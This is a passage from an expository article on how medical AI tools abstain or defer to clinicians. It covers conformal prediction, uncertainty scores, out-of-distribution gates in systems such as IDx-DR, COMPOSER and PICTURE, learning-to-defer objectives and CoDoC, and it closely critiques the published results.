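
A patient with a 92% probability of pneumonia gets a set containing only "pneumonia", so the tool answers. A patient at 30% gets both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", since each has a probability of at least 20%, and the tool abstains. A set can also be empty, as it would be for a patient at 52% if the cutoff were 0.40, because each answer would then need a probability of at least 60%.

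If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. It therefore has a 95% chance of being at or below the 95th smallest of their scores, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

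With a cutoff of 0.80, the hypothetical tool abstains when its estimated probability of disease is between 20% and 80%. Chow's rule gives the same range if an abstention is considered one-fifth as bad as an error. Both methods have the weakness of treating missed cases and false alarms as equally bad. A hospital can instead choose a different α for each diagnosis, with a smaller one for the disease that is more dangerous to miss.

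### What the 95% refers to

In conformal prediction, the share of sets that miss the true diagnosis can be lower than the error rate among single answers. Suppose the hospital applies the invented tool to the 1,000 breathless adults from the cost example and 95% of the sets contain the true diagnosis. Of the 1,000 sets, 200 hold both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", so they always contain the true diagnosis. The 50 sets that miss it must all be among the 800 that give a single answer, so the error rate for single answers is 50/800, or 6.25%, rather than 5%.

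When no set is empty, the selective risk is α divided by the coverage. If the tool gave single answers for only 500 patients, the same 50 misses would make 10% of those answers wrong. A hospital that wants at most 5% of the displayed answers to be wrong has to measure that rate separately.

Published error rates can include cases for which the system gave no single answer. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. They trained it on biopsies from 1,192 men and tested it on 794 biopsies from 123 others. Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors. With the confidence level at 99.9%, it made one and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist. The paper reports this as 1 error in 794, but the system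 gave a single answer for only 619 biopsies, so the selective risk was 1 in 619. The correction is trivial here because there was only one error.

The results were less impressive when the system graded the cancers from 1 to 5. At a confidence level of 80%, it gave a single correct grade to only 132 of the 354 cancers (37%). For another 153 (43%), it gave a set of two or more grades that included the correct one. Raising the confidence level reduces misses mainly by making the sets larger, and a pathologist may learn little from being told that a cancer is grade 2 or 3.

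The 95% is also an average over patients. In the invented cohort, 15 of the 50 misses are among the 200 people with pneumonia and 35 are among the 800 without it, so the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92.5% of patients with pneumonia and 95.6% of those without it. The guarantee allows much larger differences than this, including between groups of patients.

The argument about ranks no longer applies when the population or the equipment changes. Olsson and colleagues trained a version of their system on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on the same kind of biopsies scanned by another. The sets then missed the true diagnosis more often than the chosen rate at every confidence level. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had better results on retinal photographs from 32 datasets. They aimed for 90% of sets to contain the truth and observed between 86%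 and 95%. But they drew their calibration cases at random from the same pool as the test cases, which a hospital cannot do with the patients it will see next year. They also did not systematically assess the size of the sets, which matters because a set that holds both "disease" and "no disease" always contains the truth.

### Which scores find the errors

Conformal prediction can control an average error rate, but the number of answers it must withhold depends on how well the underlying score separates errors from correct answers. Researchers compare scores by withholding cases one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and recording the error rate among the rest. Averaging that rate over every level of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a lower value is better.

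Recent comparisons give little reason to prefer disagreement to the top probability. Sadib and colleagues trained five networks on the thyroid images and designed their system around mutual information to test whether disagreement could identify unreliable predictions. The system first withheld about 20% of images using an uncertainty score. It then used the average probability to suggest a biopsy, advise against one, or send the image to a radiologist. The table compares three uncertainty scores, with top probability taken from the average of the five networks.

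| Score used to withhold predictions | Average error rate over all levels of coverage | Images sent to a radiologist | Malignant nodules for which the system advised against biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 4.5% | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance between networks | 3.6% | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Top probability | 3.1% | 32.3% | 0.14% |

Mutual information was the worst of the three at finding errors. Its rate of 0.39% amounts to 14 of the dataset's 3,574 malignant images, compared with about 5 for top probability, although top probability sent slightly more images to radiologists. Using five networks helped only slightly. When Sadib and colleagues used the top probability from a single network, the average error rate was 3.2%.

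Jebeli and colleagues tested more diseases, using over 242,000 photographs covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. They tested three networks on each disease, and in all nine combinations the spread within an ensemble was worse than top probability at ranking errors. This is limited evidence against ensembles, because the five copies in each ensemble shared one fixed network and differed only in the last layer, so their predictions could not differ much.

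Test-time augmentation produced the largest gains in that study, but also some losses. It runs the network on 20 altered versions of the same photograph, for example rotated or slightly blurred, and measures how much the predictions vary. Jebeli and colleagues measured the share of patients one network could answer for if at most 5% of its answers were wrong. Augmentation raised that share from 4.7% to 57.3% for macular degeneration and from 43.7% to 60.8% for glaucoma. For diabetic retinopathy, it made the ranking of errors worse, and no method let any of the three networks answer for more than 6.0% of patients at that standard. A clinic that screens for all three diseases might therefore need a different score for each, even when it uses the same photograph.

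Koole and colleagues pooled 92,092 images of skin lesions from 18 sources and kept about 5,920 for testing. Of the methods tested, a deep ensemble was best at telling malignant lesions from the rest. Its error rate averaged 1.2% over all levels of coverage, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary network. The methods mostly picked out the same lesions as difficult. Withholding the 20% of lesions with the most uncertain predictions reduced the ensemble's error rate from 7.4% to 2.5%. On those figures, it would have withheld roughly 320 of its 440 errors, along with about 860 correct answers. No clinician reviewed the withheld cases, so it is unclear how many of those 860 were over-abstentions.

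MacRae and colleagues found a similar benefit in their radiotherapy models, which used clinical records as well as scans. When they removed the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions, accuracy in predicting swallowing problems rose from about 80% to over 90%, whether they estimated uncertainty with dropout sampling or an ensemble. Entropy and variance were more dependable measures of uncertainty than mutual information.

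These results seem to conflict with the 2017 retinal study, where the ordinary output was sometimes worse than chance. But Leibig and colleagues also found that the entropy of the averaged probability worked about as well as the standard deviation. That entropy depends only on the average, so most of their improvement probably came from averaging many passes and little from measuring the spread. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of models that read signals such as heart tracings, recommends an ensemble followed by a calibration step. It also recommends always comparing a method that needs more computation with a single standard network, whose probabilities are often already good estimates of uncertainty. A hospital could reasonably start with the single network, provided that it tests the scores on its own patients and for each disease.

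### Confident errors

All of these scores miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. To look for such errors, Koole and colleagues counted, for each lesion and each method, how many of the other four methods misclassified the lesion. Uncertainty rose with this count at first, as it should, but fell on the lesions that all four other methods misclassified, where overconfidence was highest. A rule that withholds only uncertain predictions will therefore let through the cases on which the models fail most consistently.

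One cause may be a shortcut in the training data. Koole and colleagues noticed that almost all the non-malignant lesions with very low uncertainty had a measurement marker beside them in the photograph. The networks appeared to associate the marker with harmless lesions, although a clinician had placed it because she thought the lesion worth measuring. This observation was informal, and they did not measure how often the marker led to errors.

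Suppose the invented pneumonia tool has learned to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, like the biased model that misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. An 84-year-old woman arrives with heart failure and no pneumonia. Five copies of the network, trained on the same records, all give her a 97% probability of pneumonia, so mutual information is zero. Temperature scaling with a T of 2 lowers this to 85%, still far above the 50% at which the tool displays "pneumonia". The conformal set contains only "pneumonia", so she becomes one of the 5% of misses that the hospital accepted in advance. A check for unfamiliar patients might not help either, because the training data include many people her age.

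## Checking whether the model is valid for this patient

A model can also be confidently wrong because its training data included nobody like the patient. Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a neural network trained to tell African mammals apart. If shown a South American jaguar, it may confidently label the animal a leopard because "unknown" is not one of its possible answers.

Part of the problem is that softmax gives percentages only to the diagnoses that the developers included, even if the patient has some other disease. The rest comes from extrapolation. Suppose a crude version of the invented pneumonia tool used only the white blood cell count, in thousands per microlitre, which often rises during a bacterial infection:

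```
z  =  0.2 × (count − 15)
p  =  1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

A count of 15 gives a 50% probability of pneumonia, and a count of 25 gives 88%. A woman with chronic leukaemia has a count of 120 because of her cancer, and nobody in the training data had a count above 40. The formula puts her probability of pneumonia above 99.9999%. Temperature scaling with a T of 2 lowers this only to 99.997%. The calculated probability keeps rising as counts go further above the range in the training data.

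In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, researchers gave ten samples of abnormal but tumour-free brain tissue to two programs that identify brain tumours from chemical marks on DNA. One program gave four samples a score above 0.9 for a broad diagnostic family. It classified three of those four as low-grade glioma, although they came from a malformed blood vessel, a case of tuberous sclerosis and an area of disordered brain tissue. Ten samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a strict confidence threshold can let such errors through.

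A hospital therefore needs a check on validity that does not depend on the model's confidence. If the two were averaged into one number, the model's 99.9999% confidence for the leukaemia patient could outweigh her unfamiliar blood count. Separate checks also help staff choose what to do next. A typical patient for whom the model is 52% confident may need another test, while a blurred image needs retaking and a patient outside the tool's remit needs a different assessment.

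### Intended use

The simplest gate compares the patient with the group on which the developers tested the tool. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*), checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A newer competitor, AEYE-DS, has a similar limit. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated it in three prospective trials with over 1,200 patients who had no earlier diagnosis.

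The software could not enforce these limits by comparing images. A 21-year-old's retina may look the same as a 22-year-old's, but the trial evidence covers only patients aged 22 and over. The software has to take age and medical history from the record, so it will miss a retinopathy diagnosis made at another clinic if nobody entered it.

Whether a model is valid for a patient also depends on the setting. COMPOSER predicts sepsis (life-threatening organ damage from the body's response to an infection). Its developers trained it on patients in emergency departments and intensive care, and they warn that they have not optimized it for ordinary wards, where staff take measurements at different intervals.

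A system's intended use also limits which diseases its answer covers. Eleven people in the IDx-DR trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received the result "not detected". So did 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The result referred only to diabetic retinopathy and swelling of the central retina, but a patient could easily think it meant her eyes were healthy. The message should therefore name the diseases the system did not assess.

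### Image quality and the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR has one algorithm for image quality and another for diagnosis. The quality algorithm checks four photographs for coverage of the required area of the retina, focus, colour balance and exposure. Within seconds, the operator sees whether the images are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the picture quality, and can then try again. After repeated failures, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils. In the trial, 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed drops.

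Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system prospectively at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider images and scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them. Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures and 819 could be analysed.

The reading centre had not completed a grading for 40 of the other 73, so there was nothing to compare with the system's output. These 40 were gaps in the trial's data, not abstentions. The system abstained on the remaining 33 because the image quality was insufficient. Its coverage was therefore 819 of the 852 people with a completed grading, or 96.1%.

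Among the 819 people, the system detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy. The trial's main results, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, are statistically adjusted and cover only these 819 people. If the system had been wrong about all 40 people without a grading, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%.

Of the 33 people whose images were too poor for a result, 10 had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among the 819 who got a result. Including these 10, 208 people had the disease, and the system flagged 173 of them (83%). If a clinic sent everyone with inadequate images to an eye specialist, 183 of the 208 (88%) would get a referral, but so would an additional 23 people without the disease. If staff did nothing about inadequate images, the 10 would go undetected.

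The 73 people left out of the analysis also differed from the 819 who were included. Of the 73, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the 819. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819, though Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race. The 73 include the people without a reference grading, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the quality gate. They are still a good reason for a clinic to record who does not get an answer.

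A new camera can change which images pass the gate. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo, a handheld successor that takes one photograph per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. It uses essentially the same quality system as the original, but its developers still ran a new prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine should likewise retest the gate on its pneumonia tool.

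### Missing and stale data

A missing blood result can be harder to notice than a blurred photograph, because software often fills the gap with a plausible number. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER fills such gaps. The algorithm updates its prediction every hour from 40 items, including vital signs, blood results and age. It keeps the old value if staff have not repeated a measurement, and substitutes an average if they never took it.

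To reduce the influence of old measurements, the model multiplies each one by a weight:

```
weight  =  2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α² × h / 24)))
```

Here h is the number of hours since the measurement, and the model learns α separately for each vital sign or blood test. With α at 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a 24-hour-old result 0.54 and a 48-hour-old result 0.24. The developers rescale the inputs so that zero represents the average in the training data, so an old result moves towards that average as its weight falls.

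This is a reasonable way to make a prediction from old data, but it can hide how little data the model has. A patient with few recent measurements starts to look average and may get a low score. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that such a score could create false confidence, and they suggest marking cases with poor data as "indeterminate".

A stricter check requires specific data before the tool makes a prediction. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe such a check for COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model that reads clinical notes. The system made a prediction only if the record contained at least one vital sign and one laboratory result from the past 24 hours and at least one of four types of note, and if the patient had not yet received antibiotics. The researchers acknowledge that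 waiting for notes could delay an alert. When they ran the system on live data, they let it use unfinished notes.

That run covered 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. COMPOSER-LLM detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as COMPOSER alone, and the reported share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. The rise is little evidence about the data conditions, because the language model was used to re-examine uncertain scores. The researchers also counted false alerts leniently. An uncertain score could trigger an alert if sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses, but they counted an alert as false only if sepsis ranked first. Because this was a silent trial, it did not measure the system's effect on care.

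The invented pneumonia tool would need different time limits for different inputs, since an oxygen reading may be out of date within an hour, while yesterday's X-ray may still be useful. The check for a missing X-ray should run outside the model, because a language model may describe an image that nobody uploaded.

### Measuring resemblance to the training cases

A patient can pass all these gates and still be unlike anyone in the training data. One way to detect this is to measure the patient's distance from the training cases. For the invented pneumonia tool, it would work as follows:

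1. Put the patient's data through the trained network and take the numbers from a late layer, just before it produces a diagnosis. These numbers, called features, summarize what the network uses to tell patients apart.
2. Compare them with the features of, say, 500 reference patients from the training data. For two lists of features, a and b, the cosine distance is 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|). It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.
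3. Average the 500 distances to get one score for the patient.
4. Set the cutoff as in conformal prediction, here at the 95th smallest score among 99 held-out patients. The tool abstains on any new patient with a higher score.

With only two features, a reference patient might have the values (3, 4). A new patient at (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. For another at (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12, or 0, so the distance is 1. If these distances are typical of how far each new patient is from the other reference patients, and the cutoff is 0.30, the tool gives a recommendation for the first patient and withholds one for the second.

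About 5% of new patients will exceed the cutoff even if they come from the same population as the held-out group. Among 1,000 such patients, the system will abstain for about 50, and many of these may be over-abstentions.

The test can miss small shifts in the data. If a laboratory changes its equipment and every result rises by 3%, each patient may stay well within the cutoff while the model's probabilities become less accurate. The test can also miss a large change if it uses cosine distance, which depends only on direction. A patient at (300, 400) has a cosine distance of zero from one at (3, 4), so the leukaemia patient would pass if her extreme blood count made all her features larger by the same factor.

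A rare disease may look like a common one. Some lung cancers, for example, cause shadows that resemble pneumonia, and a network that learned only to separate "pneumonia" from "no pneumonia" may have discarded the details that distinguish the two. The features it computes for a patient with such a cancer then lie among those of ordinary pneumonia cases. Adding more reference patients would not help, because the features no longer contain the information needed to tell the diseases apart.

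Harmless differences can also make the system withhold a recommendation unnecessarily. A pacemaker, a new style of label on the X-ray or an unusual posture may move a patient beyond the cutoff without affecting the diagnosis. Averaging the distance to all the reference patients also puts small groups at a disadvantage, since someone with a rare spinal curvature is far from most patients even if the training data included 30 people like her. Developers could measure the distance to the nearest few patients instead, but a new patient could then pass the check because of one mislabelled or unusual training case. Distance measures how unfamiliar a patient is, and developers need to test it on patients with known diagnoses to find out how well it predicts errors.

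### Tumours outside the training data

This kind of gate is most clearly needed when a model can identify only a few of the possible diagnoses. PICTURE distinguishes glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from primary central nervous system lymphoma, which can look similar under a microscope. Surgeons usually remove as much of a glioblastoma as possible, while doctors prefer to treat the lymphoma with radiation and chemotherapy. The World Health Organization recognizes about 109 types of brain and spinal cord tumour, so a program that had to choose between these two would be wrong for every other type.

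PICTURE therefore sends unfamiliar tumours to a human for review. HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence tool can differentiate glioblastomas from CNS lymphoma* (2025) lists Bayesian inference, a deep ensemble and a normalizing flow as PICTURE's methods for handling uncertainty. A normalizing flow learns how common different combinations of features are in the training data, so a very uncommon combination can signal an unfamiliar case, as a large distance can.

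The developers evaluated PICTURE on 2,141 pathology slides and tested it across five hospitals in four countries. *AI Distinguishes Glioblastoma From Look-Alike Cancers During Surgery*, Pesheva's article for Harvard Medical School, reports that PICTURE told the two cancers apart more than 98% of the time. It also identified samples from 67 types of central nervous system cancer that were neither gliomas nor lymphomas.

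The number 67 shows the variety of tumours in the test but gives no detection rate. Pesheva's account doesn't report what share of the unfamiliar samples PICTURE flagged or how many glioblastomas and lymphomas it flagged unnecessarily, and a hospital would need both figures to judge the gate. The results come from collected slides, and the researchers describe use in operating theatres as a future step. Most of the samples came from white patients, so familiar tumours from other populations could challenge the gate in ways this evaluation did not test.

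### COMPOSER on past records

COMPOSER has been tested retrospectively and in live use. Its resemblance check works much like the cosine method above, with two reference sets, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. The check uses conformal prediction's ranking of scores to test the patient's data rather than to produce a set of diagnoses. For each reference set, it calculates the share of cases that are at least as unusual as the new one. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, the model labels the case indeterminate and gives no sepsis score.

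The developers fixed the 5% in advance and tuned the reference sets on training cases. They selected cases by how much data was missing and how large the model's error was, giving more weight to detecting sepsis than to avoiding false alarms. "Indeterminate" is therefore closer to "unlike the cases on which this model worked well" than to "unlike the training data", which probably explains why the check rejected far more than 5% of cases.

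Shashikumar and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER on six groups of patients from two US health systems, using 515,720 patients for training and testing. Between 14% and 25% of the hourly predictions were indeterminate. In intensive care, the model withheld 24.6% to 27.8% of predictions for hours without sepsis and 12.4% to 13.9% of those for hours it counted as septic. In emergency departments, it withheld 13.6% to 16.1% and 6.5% to 9.9%, respectively. Few patients with sepsis received no score. In the median group, the model rejected every relevant hour for 1.1% of them.

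Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network at a hospital that had supplied no training data. COMPOSER produced about 85% fewer false alarms in intensive care (0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296) and 78% fewer in the emergency department. They credit the indeterminate label for the reduction, but COMPOSER also differed from the plain network in how it weighted old measurements and summarized the data. A fairer test of abstention would compare COMPOSER with the same model without the resemblance check.

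The paper reports that 23% of the plain network's alarms were correct, which is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Only about 3% of the intensive care hours counted as septic, so a model with 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour could have been right in at most about 9% of its alarms. This makes the size of the reported 85% improvement less certain.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating cases with a lot of missing data, for which a nurse or doctor could order more tests, from those with adequate data. They also suggest that a rising rate of indeterminate cases could prompt a review of the model.

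### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial about COMPOSER, points out that few medical models get beyond retrospective tests. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER in live use at two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who arrived before the December 2022 launch with 1,152 who arrived in the five months after. When a patient's score exceeded a threshold, the nurse who opened the record saw an alert and could contact a doctor.

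After the launch, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for factors such as season, age and severity of illness predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 fewer deaths. The hospital gave its full set of recommended sepsis care to 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

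These results are encouraging, but the estimated reduction in deaths depends heavily on the prediction. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the raw before-and-after difference was only 0.8 percentage points. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. The launch also brought staff training and greater attention to sepsis, either of which could have contributed to the improvement, and the study had no control department over the same five months.

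The study provides even less evidence about the abstention step, because it compared a period before COMPOSER's launch with one in which the model always ran with its resemblance check. Nobody used the model without the check. Boussina and colleagues do not report how many cases were indeterminate or what happened to those patients. They also did not measure the effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, whom fewer false alarms should help most.

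Nurses received an alert only for a high score, so an indeterminate case would have looked the same to them as a low-risk one. Abstention could prevent an alert, but it did not prompt anyone to examine the patient. The deployment therefore could not test whether telling staff about an abstention helps them.

To measure the effect of the resemblance check, a hospital could switch it on and off in randomly chosen weeks and store every score, including those the check withheld. It could then count the false alarms that the check prevented and the patients with sepsis whose alerts it blocked. The hospital could also compare showing "indeterminate" with showing nothing, to test whether the message leads anyone to look at the patient again.

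## Dividing cases between the model and the clinician

Confidence scores and resemblance checks assess only the model. They can make a tool abstain on a patient it will probably misdiagnose, even when the clinician who takes over is more likely to be wrong. Somebody has to diagnose the patient either way, so it makes more sense to ask whether the tool or the clinician is more likely to be right.

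In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this approach "learning to defer". They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. An ordinary abstention rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For a disease the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. The model should also account for the doctor's bias by deferring less often on patients from a group that the doctor tends to misjudge.

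### The learning-to-defer objective

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the objective for a model and a clinician working as one system. Let x be the patient's data, y the true diagnosis, h(x) the model's diagnosis and m the clinician's. A second function, r(x), is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, and c(x) is an optional cost of handing the patient over:

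```
L(h, r)  =  average of  [ (1 − r(x)) × ℓ(h(x), y)  +  r(x) × ( ℓ(m, y) + c(x) ) ]
```

The first term covers the model's errors on the cases it answers, and the second covers the clinician's errors on the cases the system defers, plus the handover penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that if the clinician's expected loss is the same for every patient, this objective is equivalent to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty, which is Chow's rule.

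With no handover cost, the best policy is to defer whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right. A handover cost makes deferral less attractive:

```
defer if   P(m = y | x) − c(x)  ≥  P(h(x) = y | x)
```

Suppose that for the invented pneumonia tool, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a handover carries a penalty of 0.05. The model's diagnosis of a man with a faint shadow on his X-ray has a 60% chance of being right, and clinicians are right about 62% of such patients. The tool should answer, because 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57, which is less than 0.60. For a woman with asthma, the model has an 85% chance of being right, but clinicians are right 95% of the time because they can listen to her chest. The tool should defer, because 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is more than 0.85. A rule that withheld every answer below 80% confidence would make the opposite choice for both patients.

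A hospital that weighs missed cases and false alarms differently can replace the loss of 1 with its own C_FN and C_FP.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible diagnoses. Softmax turns all the outputs, including "defer", into shares. The training loss for each patient is:

```
clinician wrong    −log(share of true diagnosis)
clinician right    −log(share of true diagnosis)  −  log(share of "defer")
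```

Training rewards a larger share for the true diagnosis in every case, but rewards a larger share for "defer" only in cases that the clinician got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this loss over all possible functions gives the best policy when there is no penalty for handing a case over. For the woman with asthma, if pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis, the ideal shares are 0.436 for "pneumonia", 0.077 for "no pneumonia" and 0.487, the largest, for "defer". These are the 85% and 15% probabilities of the two diagnoses and the clinician's 95% chance of being right, each divided by their sum, 1.95.

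A simpler method trains the diagnostic model alone and compares its accuracy with a separate estimate of the clinician's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to fit every patient well. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and an expert classifies one of them perfectly. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and fails to separate the classes in either. Joint training can fit the model to the other group alone, because the expert already handles the first.

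For each training case, both methods require the patient's data, the true diagnosis and the clinician's own diagnosis. The clinician must have made her diagnosis without the tool, or the record will describe a joint decision. The true diagnosis must come from a biopsy or later follow-up, because if the clinician's own opinion is treated as the truth, she will appear never to err. Such records are hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with synthetic experts.

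### CoDoC and past readings

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system that researchers at Google and DeepMind tested on radiologists' past readings. CoDoC is designed for diagnostic models that a hospital cannot alter, for example because of regulation or because another company owns them. It adds a small second model that receives only the diagnostic model's score and determines whether to use that model's answer or send the image through the normal clinical process without AI.

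It learns from past cases for which the developers have the model's score, the clinicians' reading and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often clinicians are right and wrong at each score, z. If λ is the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity, the rule works out as follows:

```
model says "disease":      defer if  (1 − λ) × H_clear(z)  >  λ × S_clear(z)
model says "no disease":   defer if  λ × S_flag(z)  >  (1 − λ) × H_flag(z)
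```

H_clear(z) is the share of all healthy patients who score z and whom clinicians clear, and H_flag(z) is the share who score z and whom clinicians diagnose with the disease. S_clear(z) and S_flag(z) are the corresponding shares of all sick patients.

Suppose the invented pneumonia tool says "pneumonia" for scores between 50% and 60%. Clinicians cleared some past patients with these scores. Those cleared patients make up 4% of all healthy patients and 1% of all sick ones, so deferring to clinicians in this range would raise specificity by 4 points and lower sensitivity by 1. With λ at 0.5, the weighted gain of 2 exceeds the weighted loss of 0.5, so the tool defers. With λ at 0.9, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.9, so the tool answers.

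Few patients in a screening programme have cancer, so the estimates at any single score are unreliable. CoDoC smooths them using data from nearby scores. Smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets, but it beat a direct search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

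| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to the first radiologist, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

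The best evidence for CoDoC is the fourth row, where both figures are slightly higher than for double reading. Human readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7. False positives fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a reduction of about a fifth, although the abstract reports 25%.

Some of the other improvements involve a trade-off. Dvijotham and colleagues accepted a measure as "non-inferior" if it fell by less than 5 percentage points. The setting with 71.0% sensitivity would detect about 14 more cancers than double reading but cause roughly 250 more false positives. When CoDoC deferred to one radiologist, it needed only 0.15 readings per examination. The paper describes this setting's accuracy as superior to double reading, but on the table's figures it would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

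In an American dataset with a single radiologist per examination, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of human readings. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 examinations with cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by over 3 percentage points.

Deferral cannot help if the clinician has nothing to add. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The other two were markedly better than the radiologists, and CoDoC did not improve them. To check whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it barely improved on the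 two programs. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings for CoDoC as "hypothetical". The evaluation used archived readings, so when CoDoC "deferred", the researchers looked up what radiologists had decided years earlier.

### Auditor models and simulated clinicians

With CoDoC, either the model or the clinician decides. In many hospital tools, though, the clinician makes every decision, and the designer has to predict whether seeing the model's output would improve or worsen the clinician's decisions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, by Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, explores this with a second model that audits the first and hides predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain.

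The study used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model had two tasks, neither of them diagnostic. For triage, it predicted whether a patient would die during the visit or enter intensive care within 24 hours, using records of 60,361 patients at Vanderbilt and 393,576 at Beth Israel. For discharge, it predicted whether a patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days, using records of about 58,800 patients at Vanderbilt and 363,145 at Beth Israel.

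Brown and colleagues compared three auditors. One used logistic regression to predict the model's errors, another used decision trees to predict them, and the third used decision trees to predict high uncertainty. The logistic regression auditor also took the clinician's prediction as an input, so a hospital that adopted it would have to ask for the clinician's prediction before deciding whether to show the model's.

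No clinician took part in the study. Brown and colleagues took each clinician's initial judgment from the records, using the urgency score from triage or the decision to admit or discharge. They then simulated her response to the model with two rules:

1. She accepts the prediction every time if the patient is elderly, takes many medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or arrives with a severe complaint. For all other patients, she accepts it 20% of the time.
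2. She changes her judgment only if the model predicts a worse outcome than she did. In triage this makes the patient more urgent, and at discharge it means admitting someone she would have sent home.

If the auditor hid a prediction, the simulated clinician kept her original judgment. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Auditor hides some predictions (range of three auditors) |
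|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

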